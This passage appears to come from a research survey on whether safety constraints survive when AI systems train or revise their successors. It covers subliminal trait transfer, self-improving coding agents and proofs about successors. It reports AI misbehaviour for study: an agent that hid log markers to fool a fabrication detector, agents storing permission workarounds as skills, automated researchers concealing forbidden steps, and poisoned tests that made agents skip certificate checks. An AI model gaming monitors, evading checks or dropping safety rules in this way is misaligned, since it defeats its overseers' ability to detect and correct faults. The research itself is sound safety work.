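Whatever the examples are about, a training step cannot move the student against the teacher's shift, and it moves the student partly along that shift unless the shift has no effect on the outputs. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for sufficiently small steps. The theorem does not determine how strong the resulting preference will be after thousands of steps, so it is consistent with the uneven results. The calculation does not apply if the student and teacher start from different parameters.

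The experiments mostly support this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different starting models. But later work, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), found weak transfer between different starting models. It also discusses *phantom transfer*, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions in words and a filter removes every answer that seems to mention or favour the target. The preference still passes to the student, even between models from different companies. Follow-up work found faint traces of meaning in the remaining answers, which human readers and AI judges could often identify. A trait may therefore pass by a route specific to one starting model, or through hints that any model can pick up.

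Researchers have also disputed whether the number experiments show more than a quirk of one training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, point out that most experiments on openly available models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on, whose *rank* limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. They found the strongest transfer at middling ranks and none when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at middling ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks.

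The second result depended on the amount of data. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student trained on all its parameters named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one trained with a rank-1 LoRA add-on did so 87 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, both methods produced strong transfer. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer without making the students incoherent, so these figures show what can happen, not what usually happens. They still refute the claim that LoRA is necessary. They also mean that nobody can certify a dataset as harmless from the data alone, since the same numbers may have no effect under one training method and a large effect under another.

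### Ten generations of owls

Most of this work stops after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a Qwen model on text about owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first model generated. Each later generation was another fresh copy, trained on the previous student's numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about choosing an animal. Across three chains, the average share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6 per cent in generation 1 and 21.1 per cent in generation 10. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

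This gives a rough measurement of c, the factor by which an inherited error grows or shrinks, for one artificial trait. Each student kept on average 86 per cent of its predecessor's rate between generations 1 and 5, and 93 per cent between generations 5 and 10. The trait faded more slowly in the later generations, and ten generations are too few to show whether it would ever disappear. Every student began as a clean copy of the original model. Vo and colleagues did not test a chain in which each generation continues from its predecessor's parameters, as a company might do when it updates a product. The trait might grow in such a chain.

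The researchers had picked two of the three chains because their teachers' answers mostly passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote so many words among its numbers that little data passed, and the trait died out. Teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every answer, yet the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. A checker who looked only at the teachers' behaviour could not have predicted which would pass the trait on.

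Testing the student can also miss a fault if the test omits or changes the opening instruction used in training. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that Qwen had received during training, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned an owl. Nief and colleagues had found the same dependence in single students. One student, trained under an instruction that named it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under that instruction and in about 1 per cent under Qwen's own.

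### What could replace the comparison of bits?

Thompson's fault survives because every compiler in the line descends from a corrupted one, and Wheeler's method exposes it by starting a second line from a different compiler. A similar remedy might work for subliminal learning, since passing a trait through number lists largely depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. But step 4 is a problem for models. Source code determines a compiler's behaviour so tightly that T's peculiarities vanish after one more compilation, while training data constrain a model much less. Two sound models with different teachers or starting points will therefore differ in nearly all their parameters and many of their answers.

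Repeating the original training exactly would not help, because it would amount to Wheeler's step 1, and the new student would prefer owls as the old one did.

Engineers could compare behaviour instead. Suppose D2's new people detector learned from examples that D1 generated. The engineers could train a second people detector from a different starting model, with examples from an unrelated source, and run both through the same encounters. If the two disagree in 40 of 30,000 encounters, the engineers should examine those 40. If they never disagree, the 3/N rule gives a likely upper limit on how often they would disagree in encounters of the kind sampled. This is weaker evidence than a match between compilers, because the fault may appear only under conditions missing from the sample, and both detectors may fail on the same hard cases.

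More training runs could help locate the source of a fault. If the fault appears only when D1's starting model is trained on D1's examples, it probably travelled by the route that needs a common origin. If it appears when any starting model is trained on D1's examples, the examples probably contain hints of it. If it appears whatever the examples, it was probably already in the starting model or comes from something else the runs share. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* notes that similar failures in several descendants do not prove that one system passed them on. Showing that requires separate tests of the descendants and a record of where each came from.

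The same record would have to show that the second line is independent. Wheeler could argue that Intel and the makers of GCC were separate organisations with separate code, but two language models from separate companies may have learned from the same web pages, including pages that other models wrote. Vo and colleagues note that real training histories form a network, in which lines of influence can split and rejoin.

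A checker can also compare the data with data from elsewhere. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) convert a dataset's answers into numerical summaries of their meaning, subtract the summaries of clean models' answers to the same prompts, and list the topics closest to what remains. When the comparison model was a clean copy of the same teacher, this method pointed to the hidden topic in 97 per cent of cases, with 7 per cent false alarms. With other models, the figures were 57 and 11 per cent. Unrelated models provide more independent evidence, but their different styles add noise to the comparison. Each test dataset came entirely from a teacher with a single bias, which made the task easier.

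It may be possible to recover the instruction behind a list of numbers, even though the list has no topic. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a written instruction that would make the data more likely. Given numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls, the method produced an instruction to be passionately in love with owls. One rival method produced "Bumblebee like birds", and another produced an ordinary request to be helpful.

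Finally, engineers can examine the model's internal activity. Vo and colleagues measured how the first teachers' activity differed from the original model's, and found that the tenth-generation students still differed in the same direction, even under the blank instruction, when they never mentioned owls. That measurement requires teachers already known to have the trait, but another test requires only a student and the original model. When Vo and colleagues added the average difference between the two to the original model's activity, that model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers under the blank instruction. The same procedure produced no mentions of owls when they used students from the owl-free control chain or the chain that died out. But Vo and colleagues knew to count mentions of owls because they had given the first teachers that trait, whereas engineers examining D2 would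 have to decide which faults to look for.

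## Do safety constraints survive when today's AI systems revise themselves?

In the owl experiments, a trait passed from one model to the next, but researchers carried out every step. Other experiments leave more of the work to the AI system, usually a coding *agent*. An agent is a language model plus the instructions, memory and software tools that let it act on a computer. It edits its own instructions and tools, and the edited version is its successor. The language model usually stays the same, so engineers can read most of what changes between generations.

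### When a failure becomes hereditary

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives a hypothetical example of two coding agents that lack permission for something they need to do and find the same way around the check. One agent keeps nothing from the episode, so its failure ends with the task. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score, and uses the skill again in later tasks. A model trained on records of those tasks may learn the workaround too.

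Both agents broke the same rule in the same way, but the second stored the workaround as a skill, the scoring selected for it, and later versions can inherit it. A checker can refuse to store the skill, count permission violations in the score, or search the successor for the workaround. The survey suggests building security checks into selection, because a score that counts only finished tasks will keep favouring the shortcut.

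A system can also store a skill without the conditions that made it safe. In the warehouse, D1 might switch off a cart's person detector to test the motors in an empty hall. If it saves that step as "how to start a cart that will not move", D2 inherits a repair that breaks the one-metre rule, even though D1 never endangered anyone.

To gather evidence about a chain of systems, researchers therefore have to track a failure beyond the system where it began. In some well-known experiments, a model behaves differently when its input suggests it is being observed. The survey notes that these experiments alone do not show drift across updates.

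### Successors chosen by test score

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

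After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system did better than a version in which the original agent did all the editing and one with no archive to go back to. The gains also carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19 per cent and the best one scored 59.5 per cent.

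The 80 iterations produced fewer than 80 successive generations, since many agents share a parent, and the best agent may be only a few edits from the original. The archive's entry test covers only ability. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in isolation, monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour in those runs, but they did not measure compliance with a safety rule before and after the changes. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations.

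A side experiment shows how selection by score can go wrong. The language model sometimes made up the output of a software tool it had never run, such as a report that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this, scoring each agent from 0 to 2 with a detector that relied on markers in the agent's logs. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a perfect 2 after only two edits in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers, against instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the problem remained. The runner-up, which scored 1.67, had actually reduced the fabrication.

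A checker who adopted the top scorer would have chosen the wrong agent. That agent would also tend to have more offspring in the archive, since high scorers are more likely to become parents. This kind of cheating was more frequent when Zhang and colleagues left the detector's code visible to the agents, but it happened here even though they had hidden the code. It became clear only from the edit itself.

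### Losing constraints through ordinary work

A safety constraint can weaken even without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term *misevolution* for self-revision that leads to unintended harm. They examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and *workflow*, the sequence of steps it follows to produce an answer.

In the memory experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests, first without the saved strategies and then with them. In the workflow experiment, they ran a 20-iteration search for the arrangement of steps that scored best on coding problems. They also tried a simple remedy in each experiment. In the first, they added an instruction to treat memories only as references, and in the second,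 an instruction to pay attention to safety.

| Harmful coding requests | Before | After self-revision | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fall in refusals overstates the harm from memory, because after revision the agent did not refuse a quarter of the requests but failed to complete them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the content of the saved strategies weakened the refusals or whether any long block of programming advice would have done the same. The cause is clearer in the workflow, where the winning arrangement made three attempts and then selected the best. The selection step tended to favor the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the more harmful one.

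Shao and colleagues also tracked how safety changed over time, and found two very different patterns. Two Qwen models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding problems they had made up, with a safety test every ten steps. Their rate of safe answers declined gradually. The researchers found that safety also fell in a related model, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards raised that model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the starting level.

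By contrast, the safety of a customer-service agent with a growing memory was stable until round 60 of a 100-round simulation and then collapsed. The researchers gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds, and five consecutive checks had given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. A limit on accumulated drift could have stopped the self-training models in time, but it could not have given advance warning that this agent would learn the wrong lesson from one refund.

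A further test by Shao and colleagues isolates the effect of memory better. They wrote 40 case histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. The models then acted against the interests of the user or the company in about 72 per cent of cases on average. They never did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat the memories as references reduced the figure to 51 per cent.

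In a test of tool reuse, agents built on eight different models received 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, which contained a security hazard. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5 per cent of second tasks, the stored tool was flawed, so the agent had carried a fault forward. In the other 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, so the failure arose in the second task. The 34.5 per cent figure does not show that reusing tools is worse than writing new code for every task, since agents that write new code make security mistakes too.

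### A bad lesson from a contaminated test

Thompson's attacker had to alter a compiler. Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* whether an attacker with no direct access to an agent could corrupt its successors through the tests it learns from.

The constraint in their experiment concerns secure web connections. A program that fetches a page should check the server's certificate, which is evidence of the server's identity. Skipping the check can be reasonable on a company's internal test server, but on the open internet it lets an attacker impersonate a site. The contaminated tests used certificates that the program had no reason to trust, so only code that skipped the check could pass. A matching set of clean tests used valid certificates.

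The experiment covered three systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. SICA rewrites the instructions for its own coder and submits each change to a committee of language models. Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also revise the part of itself that proposes revisions. Each run lasted 4 to 12 generations. The resulting agent then solved ten new tasks three times each, none of which called for skipping the check.

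In seven of the 11 contaminated runs, the agent skipped the check in all 30 answers, while in the other four it never did. Each of those seven agents was also the one a user would have adopted based on its score. None of the 240 answers from eight clean runs skipped the check, so the contaminated tests were the cause. The clean runs are also modest evidence that a constraint can survive several generations when no test rewards breaking it, but eight runs are too few to show more than that. Even if 31 per cent of such runs lost the rule, eight in a row would still have about a 5 per cent chance of keeping it.

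The result depended on both the language model and the system around it, so approving each separately would not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, resisted in both runs inside the Darwin Gödel Machine, where it wrote tools that were safe by default. The same model skipped the check every time after contaminated runs in SICA and Hyperagents. The Darwin Gödel Machine was vulnerable only after the researchers rewrote one of its internal instructions, which originally told agents to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno believe that this protection was accidental, since nobody wrote the instruction with security in mind.

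Greater ability could even make things worse. In preliminary trials, only Sonnet 4.5 discovered that the hidden test answers were still in the history of the files it received, and it used them.

SICA's review committee approved the bad instructions. In the Qwen runs, all three reviewers supported making the exception universal, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the agent described the behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a narrower rule, but the committee asked for simpler wording and the unconditional instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was security. It approved the first change, reasoning that the exception applied only to test environments, and afterwards half the answers to new tasks were unsafe. It rejected the next change, and the answers became safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest that a security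 veto should be binding and independent of test scores.

To test whether the fault would last, the researchers took one affected agent from each system and let it keep revising itself, for about ten more generations in the Darwin Gödel Machine, five in Hyperagents and four in SICA. The table gives the number of answers, out of 30, that still skipped the check.

| Tests in the later generations | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
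|---|---|---|---|
| The same contaminated tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests written against this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tests had almost no effect because code that skips the certificate check still fetches the page and passes. The general security tests included a task about certificates, but its wording often failed to trigger the inherited behaviour, so agents that still had the fault passed it about half the time. Only tests designed by people who already knew about the fault made much difference. Even then, SICA kept a conditional version of the instruction, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its old unsafe tool beside a new safe one. Only Hyperagents deleted the instruction completely.

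The fault in Thompson's compiler survived recompilation because the compiler reinserted it each time. A fault in these agents can persist without such a mechanism, because each successor begins as an edited copy of its parent and an instruction stays until something gives the agent a reason to remove it. But the fault is in readable text or code, so an engineer who read the successor's instructions would probably notice an order to disable a security check. This safeguard requires that someone still be reading the instructions at generation 20.

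The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks because every task in the contaminated set pushed towards the same fault, and nobody yet knows whether a few bad tasks among many good ones would have the same effect. Other faults spread less reliably. When the contaminated tests favoured skipping a check on digital signatures, the fault appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 answers, depending on the system. Attempts to induce a hidden back door mostly failed.

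### Can automated researchers repair the damage?

AI systems can also strengthen constraints. In an Anthropic study from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in other models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. The models were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

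For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, receive a score, and then try again with the others' results in view. On each safety benchmark b, the score measures how much of the gap to perfect performance the training closed:

closed(b) = (score after − score before)/(1 − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 64 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 1 per cent on another would have a geometric mean of 8 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 32.5 per cent. A method that does not improve every benchmark scores zero. A method that significantly damages the model's general abilities is disqualified, whatever its safety score.

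The agents reduced all ten faults, and for each fault the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of a series of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In an early trial closer to a real chain of successors, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released version on the same ten faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had introduced an earlier Anthropic agent in March that reduced several faults of this kind with little human help.

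Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

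The Anthropic results suggest that r, the earlier repair model's chance of restoring a lost rule, could be large for faults that have good benchmarks, but they are much weaker evidence about other faults. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The study's title has also gained the qualifier "well-characterized", which was missing from the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Roesner and Kohno's agents fit the same pattern. Tests aimed at the known fault largely removed it, but general security tests did not.

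The study also covers only the repair, not later generations. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model undergoes as it is developed into the next one.

Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the automated researchers' working records and excluded the 2.4 per cent, about 38, in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some concealed a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since the 2.4 per cent includes only detected cheating. The reviewer that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

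### What the research has measured

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) is a census of 114 studies of self-improving AI, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60 per cent tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it, and only 22 per cent audited two or more reruns of the whole process. When a person independently coded a random sample, the figures were lower, at 45 and 14 per cent.

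Tests on unused tasks matter because a system's own feedback can become more favorable while its performance does not improve. In one study cited by the census, a model's internal judge accepted more of its answers over time, but their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Reruns matter because a single successful run may be luck. Roesner and Kohno's work looks fairly strong by these standards, since they used new tasks and clean controls and ran most combinations of model and system twice.

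Evidence is scarcest for the claim that the improvement procedure itself gets better. Of the 26 studies that make this claim, 23 report some related comparison, but only four ran what the census calls a *swap test*, which gives an earlier and a later procedure the same starting point and budget.

Suppose design system D1 improves a cart controller's score on a delivery test from 50 to 70, and design system D2 then improves it from 70 to 80. D2 produced the best controller so far, but it isn't necessarily the better designer, because D1 might also have reached 80 if it had continued, and D2 may have used more computing time. In a swap test, engineers give both systems the original controller and the same amount of computing, then test the results on tasks that neither has used. If D1 reaches 70 again and D2 reaches 75, D2 has the better design procedure for that starting point, though engineers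 would need to repeat the test several times to see whether the difference was luck.

Zhang and colleagues compared a system that revises its own editor with one whose editor never changes. Their comparison can show that self-revision helped over a whole run, but not that the later editor is better than the earlier one, because the two systems' editors soon have different agents to work on.

The census examines five types of claim, all about performance: a better final system, gains that accumulate, gains that recur when the process is rerun, a better improvement procedure, and improvements in that procedure that grow over time. None is about keeping a constraint. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* finds that, in the studies it selected, evaluations of systems that reuse their improvement procedures also focus more on capability than on whether constraints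 hold and people can still intervene. It reports little evidence about whether repairs last across successive systems.

The swap test could be adapted to constraints fairly easily. Engineers would give D1 and D2 the same controller and budget, have each produce many successors, and count how many break the one-metre rule. To test the inheritance requirement, they would also have both write new design systems and examine the controllers those systems produce. D2 could beat D1 on delivery speed and still fail if more of its descendants drove too close to people.

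## Can a builder prove that its successor will keep the rules?

Engineers who count the descendants of D2 that break the one-metre rule learn only about the descendants they check. A proof could cover every controller that D2 will ever write, including those for carts that don't exist yet. To get a proof, someone has to describe D2, the carts and the rule in a formal language, and D2 has to be the kind of program that people can prove things about.

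### The Gödel machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects its successors by test score, is named after a design that relied on proof alone. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program with two parts. One does the machine's ordinary work, and the other searches for proofs about the machine, using axioms that describe its hardware, environment, initial code and *utility*, a number for how well it is expected to perform over its remaining lifetime.

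The search tries out programs that write proofs, and pairs each proof with a candidate program for rewriting the machine. The machine runs the candidate only if the proof ends in a theorem of this form:

utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing to search

The rewrite may change anything, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine does not take a small gain now if it is worth more to keep searching, since it could find a better rewrite later. Some proofs are easy, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. The machine can prove that this change is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either making it or continuing to search.

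The machine also protects its goal, because it can replace its utility function only if the replacement is useful by the standard of the present one. But if the designers left the one-metre rule out of the utility function, the machine will keep that omission too. If they included the rule as a penalty, the machine may accept the penalty in exchange for faster deliveries. To make the rule a constraint, they would have to add it to the theorem as a separate condition.

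Schmidhuber argues that a proof about the first rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, since their effects are part of the utility. The proof therefore has to account for those effects, but his argument does not show that such a proof exists, and nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The machine can double the speed of a subroutine without settling whether its axioms are consistent, but the question is much harder to avoid when the rewritten machine will act on new proofs of its own, because the value of the rewrite then depends on whether those proofs lead to true conclusions.

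### Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They asked when an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that works the same way, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Two years later, Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* took up the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds greater than one's own. D1 cannot work out in advance every controller that D2 will write, or it would not need D2. It has to reason from general facts about D2, such as that it installs a controller only after proving it safe.

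Let T be the formal system in which both D1 and D2 write their proofs, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". D2 installs a controller C only if T proves safe(C). D1 wants to prove, also in T, that every controller D2 installs is safe. It knows □safe(C) and needs safe(C), so the missing step is

□safe(C) → safe(C)

for every C. This looks harmless, since anybody who relies on T already believes it. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can supply this step only where nobody needs it. With ⊢ meaning "proves", his theorem is:

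If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can prove φ itself. To see how this affects D1, let X be a controller that ignores its sensors and always drives at full speed, and let φ be the false statement safe(X). Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. By Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, there is a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. If T proves ψ, then by step 1 it also proves □ψ → φ.
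3. If T proves ψ, it can also check that proof, so it proves □ψ.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if T proves ψ then it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
5. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, and therefore proves □ψ → φ.
6. By step 1, □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
7. Having proved ψ, T also proves □ψ, and with step 5 it proves φ.

T has now proved that X is safe. The argument used no facts about X, so D1 would have to accept every controller. If φ is the statement 0 = 1, the same steps give Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

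If T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, D1 will never be in this position. It will fail to prove the missing step and will reject D2, even though D2 is exactly as careful as D1. The obstacle therefore stops good successors rather than letting bad ones through. A builder under pressure to deliver could get past it by lowering its standard of proof.

### Ways round the obstacle

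One way is to give each successor a weaker formal system than its builder's. Let T₀ be some ordinary system, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus the assumption that whatever Tₖ proves is true. A builder that uses Tₖ₊₁ can then approve a successor that uses Tₖ. If D1 starts with T₅₀, D2 gets T₄₉, and so on until D51 has T₀ and cannot approve any further successor by this method. Later designs may be more ingenious even though their formal systems are weaker. Logicians can extend the sequence of systems beyond every finite number, but a chain of successors that starts anywhere in it and moves to a weaker system each time still ends after finitely many steps.

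*The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) describes another approach, *model polymorphism*, in an interview with Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind. The builder proves that an action is safe for some number of further steps, without specifying the number. If D1's approval covers k steps, D2's needs to cover only k − 1, but since neither proof mentions a particular number, both systems can use the same written standard. The drawback is that no single proof covers an unlimited future. Kumar's team tried to implement this approach for agents in a toy world called Botworld, using a theorem prover, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. They built much of the groundwork, but Kumar called the task a massive undertaking and reported no finished agent.

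A system that did trust its equals outright could run into Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox*. Suppose a design system must eventually replace a worn sensor but has no deadline. D2 reasons that D3 will either replace it or prove that a later system will, so D2 can leave it alone. D3 reasons the same way about D4, and the sensor is never replaced. The paradox affects duties that must be performed eventually. A prohibition such as the one-metre rule is less vulnerable, because a cart that breaks it does so at a definite moment.

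Another way around Löb's theorem is to use probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might give its successor's conclusions a high probability without having proved them true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this idea to sketch some first results in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them in its later selves.

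Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, covering every situation it might meet. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself. This is because every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without modification, so the two must score equally. But this agent makes all its choices in one decision, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

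The second theorem covers an agent that chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but requires the agent to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and would then have a reason to rewrite itself. The theorem assumes that such cases never arise. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and they then look for weaker assumptions.

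Even if the assumptions held, these results would help only partly with a safety rule. An agent with no wish to change itself will keep a badly written rule as faithfully as a good one. The model also assumes that self-modifications always do what the agent intended, so the theorems do not cover a rewrite that drops the rule by mistake. Kumar mentions another possible solution, *logical inductors*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but this too would replace proof with confidence.

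### A small checker that stays the same

Engineers can avoid the obstacle more simply by not asking D1 to approve D2's reasoning at all. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*, a way to run programs from untrusted sources. One early use was for packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system, where a bad program could crash the whole machine. In the warehouse, it would work like this:

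1. The engineers write the one-metre rule in a formal language.
2. D2 writes a controller and a proof that the controller obeys the rule.
3. A small fixed program, K, reads the controller and derives a formula whose truth would guarantee that the controller obeys the rule.
4. K checks that each line of D2's proof follows from earlier lines or from the axioms, and that the last line is the formula.
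5. The cart runs the controller only if K accepts the proof.

K does not need to evaluate D2. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity or a huge amount of computing, but checking a finished one is routine. If somebody tampers with the controller on the way, K either rejects it or has a valid proof that the altered version is safe as well.

Löb's theorem does not block this approach, because K uses an actual proof of safe(C) for one particular C and never the general statement □safe(C) → safe(C). The engineers do have to believe that T is sound, which T itself cannot justify. They base that belief on mathematicians' long experience with the axioms and on reading K, which is small enough to read.

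This also changes how the inheritance requirement applies to D2. The engineers now have to show that no controller can reach a cart without passing K, and that no design system can alter K, the rule or the installation procedure, instead of showing that D2 and all its descendants will reason well. That claim concerns file permissions and cryptographic keys. It stays the same from generation 1 to generation 50, but it fails if someone later asks D7 to modernise the installation software.

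Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that a machine under such an arrangement cannot take safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity. D2 might write an excellent controller but fail to prove it safe, in which case the warehouse could not use it.

### Provers and compilers that replace themselves

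K can start slow and become faster. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis developed, starts with a simple checker that accepts only the most basic steps of logic. Proofs in these small steps become enormously long, so the user writes a second checker that accepts larger steps, and uses the first to prove that everything the second accepts also has a proof in basic steps. Milawa then switches to the second checker, which can help justify a third, and so on. Each checker after the first is a successor that the previous one has approved.

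With □₁ for "the first checker accepts a proof of" and □₂ for the same about the second, the statement that Milawa needs is

□₂φ → □₁φ

This does not claim that φ is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The second checker can prove only what the first could have proved with enough time and memory. Milawa therefore becomes faster over its generations but not logically stronger, and a builder whose successor used new axioms would face the old obstacle again. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used another prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core of about 2,000 lines follows that logic, down to the machine code. HOL4 uses a stronger logic than Milawa's, and its own soundness is still an assumption.

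In a sense, a proof about a compiler can also cover its successor. CakeML, which Kumar helped to create, is a compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML. Its makers have proved in HOL4 that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies, except that it may stop early if memory runs out. CakeML is written in a language it can compile, so the theorem applies when it compiles itself. The best-known verified compiler, CompCert, cannot compile itself because it compiles C and is written in another language.

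Suppose people have proved the sources s₁, s₂, s₃, … of successive compiler versions correct, and each version's executable compiles the next version's source. If executable n is correct, it translates sₙ₊₁ faithfully, and since sₙ₊₁ describes a correct compiler, executable n + 1 is correct too. By induction, if the first executable is correct, so are all the others, however long the series. A back door like Thompson's could enter only through the first executable or the prover. Diverse double-compiling can show that an executable matches its source, but this proof also covers what the source does.

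The induction succeeds where D1 failed because it concerns what programs do, not which proofs to believe. A compiler has no theorems of its own for its builder to trust. All the proofs are in HOL4, which stays the same from one generation to the next.

A 2026 proposal would use such compilers to study safe self-improvement more generally. Its challenge is to build a compiler that compiles itself, runs many searches in parallel for faster versions of a program, and has a proof of everything that matters about the result, not only that its answers are right. Compilers suit this work because people can state precisely what a correct one does, and because faster code would make AI cheaper to run. Nobody has yet met the whole challenge, and the proposal warns of two problems that would also affect a cart.

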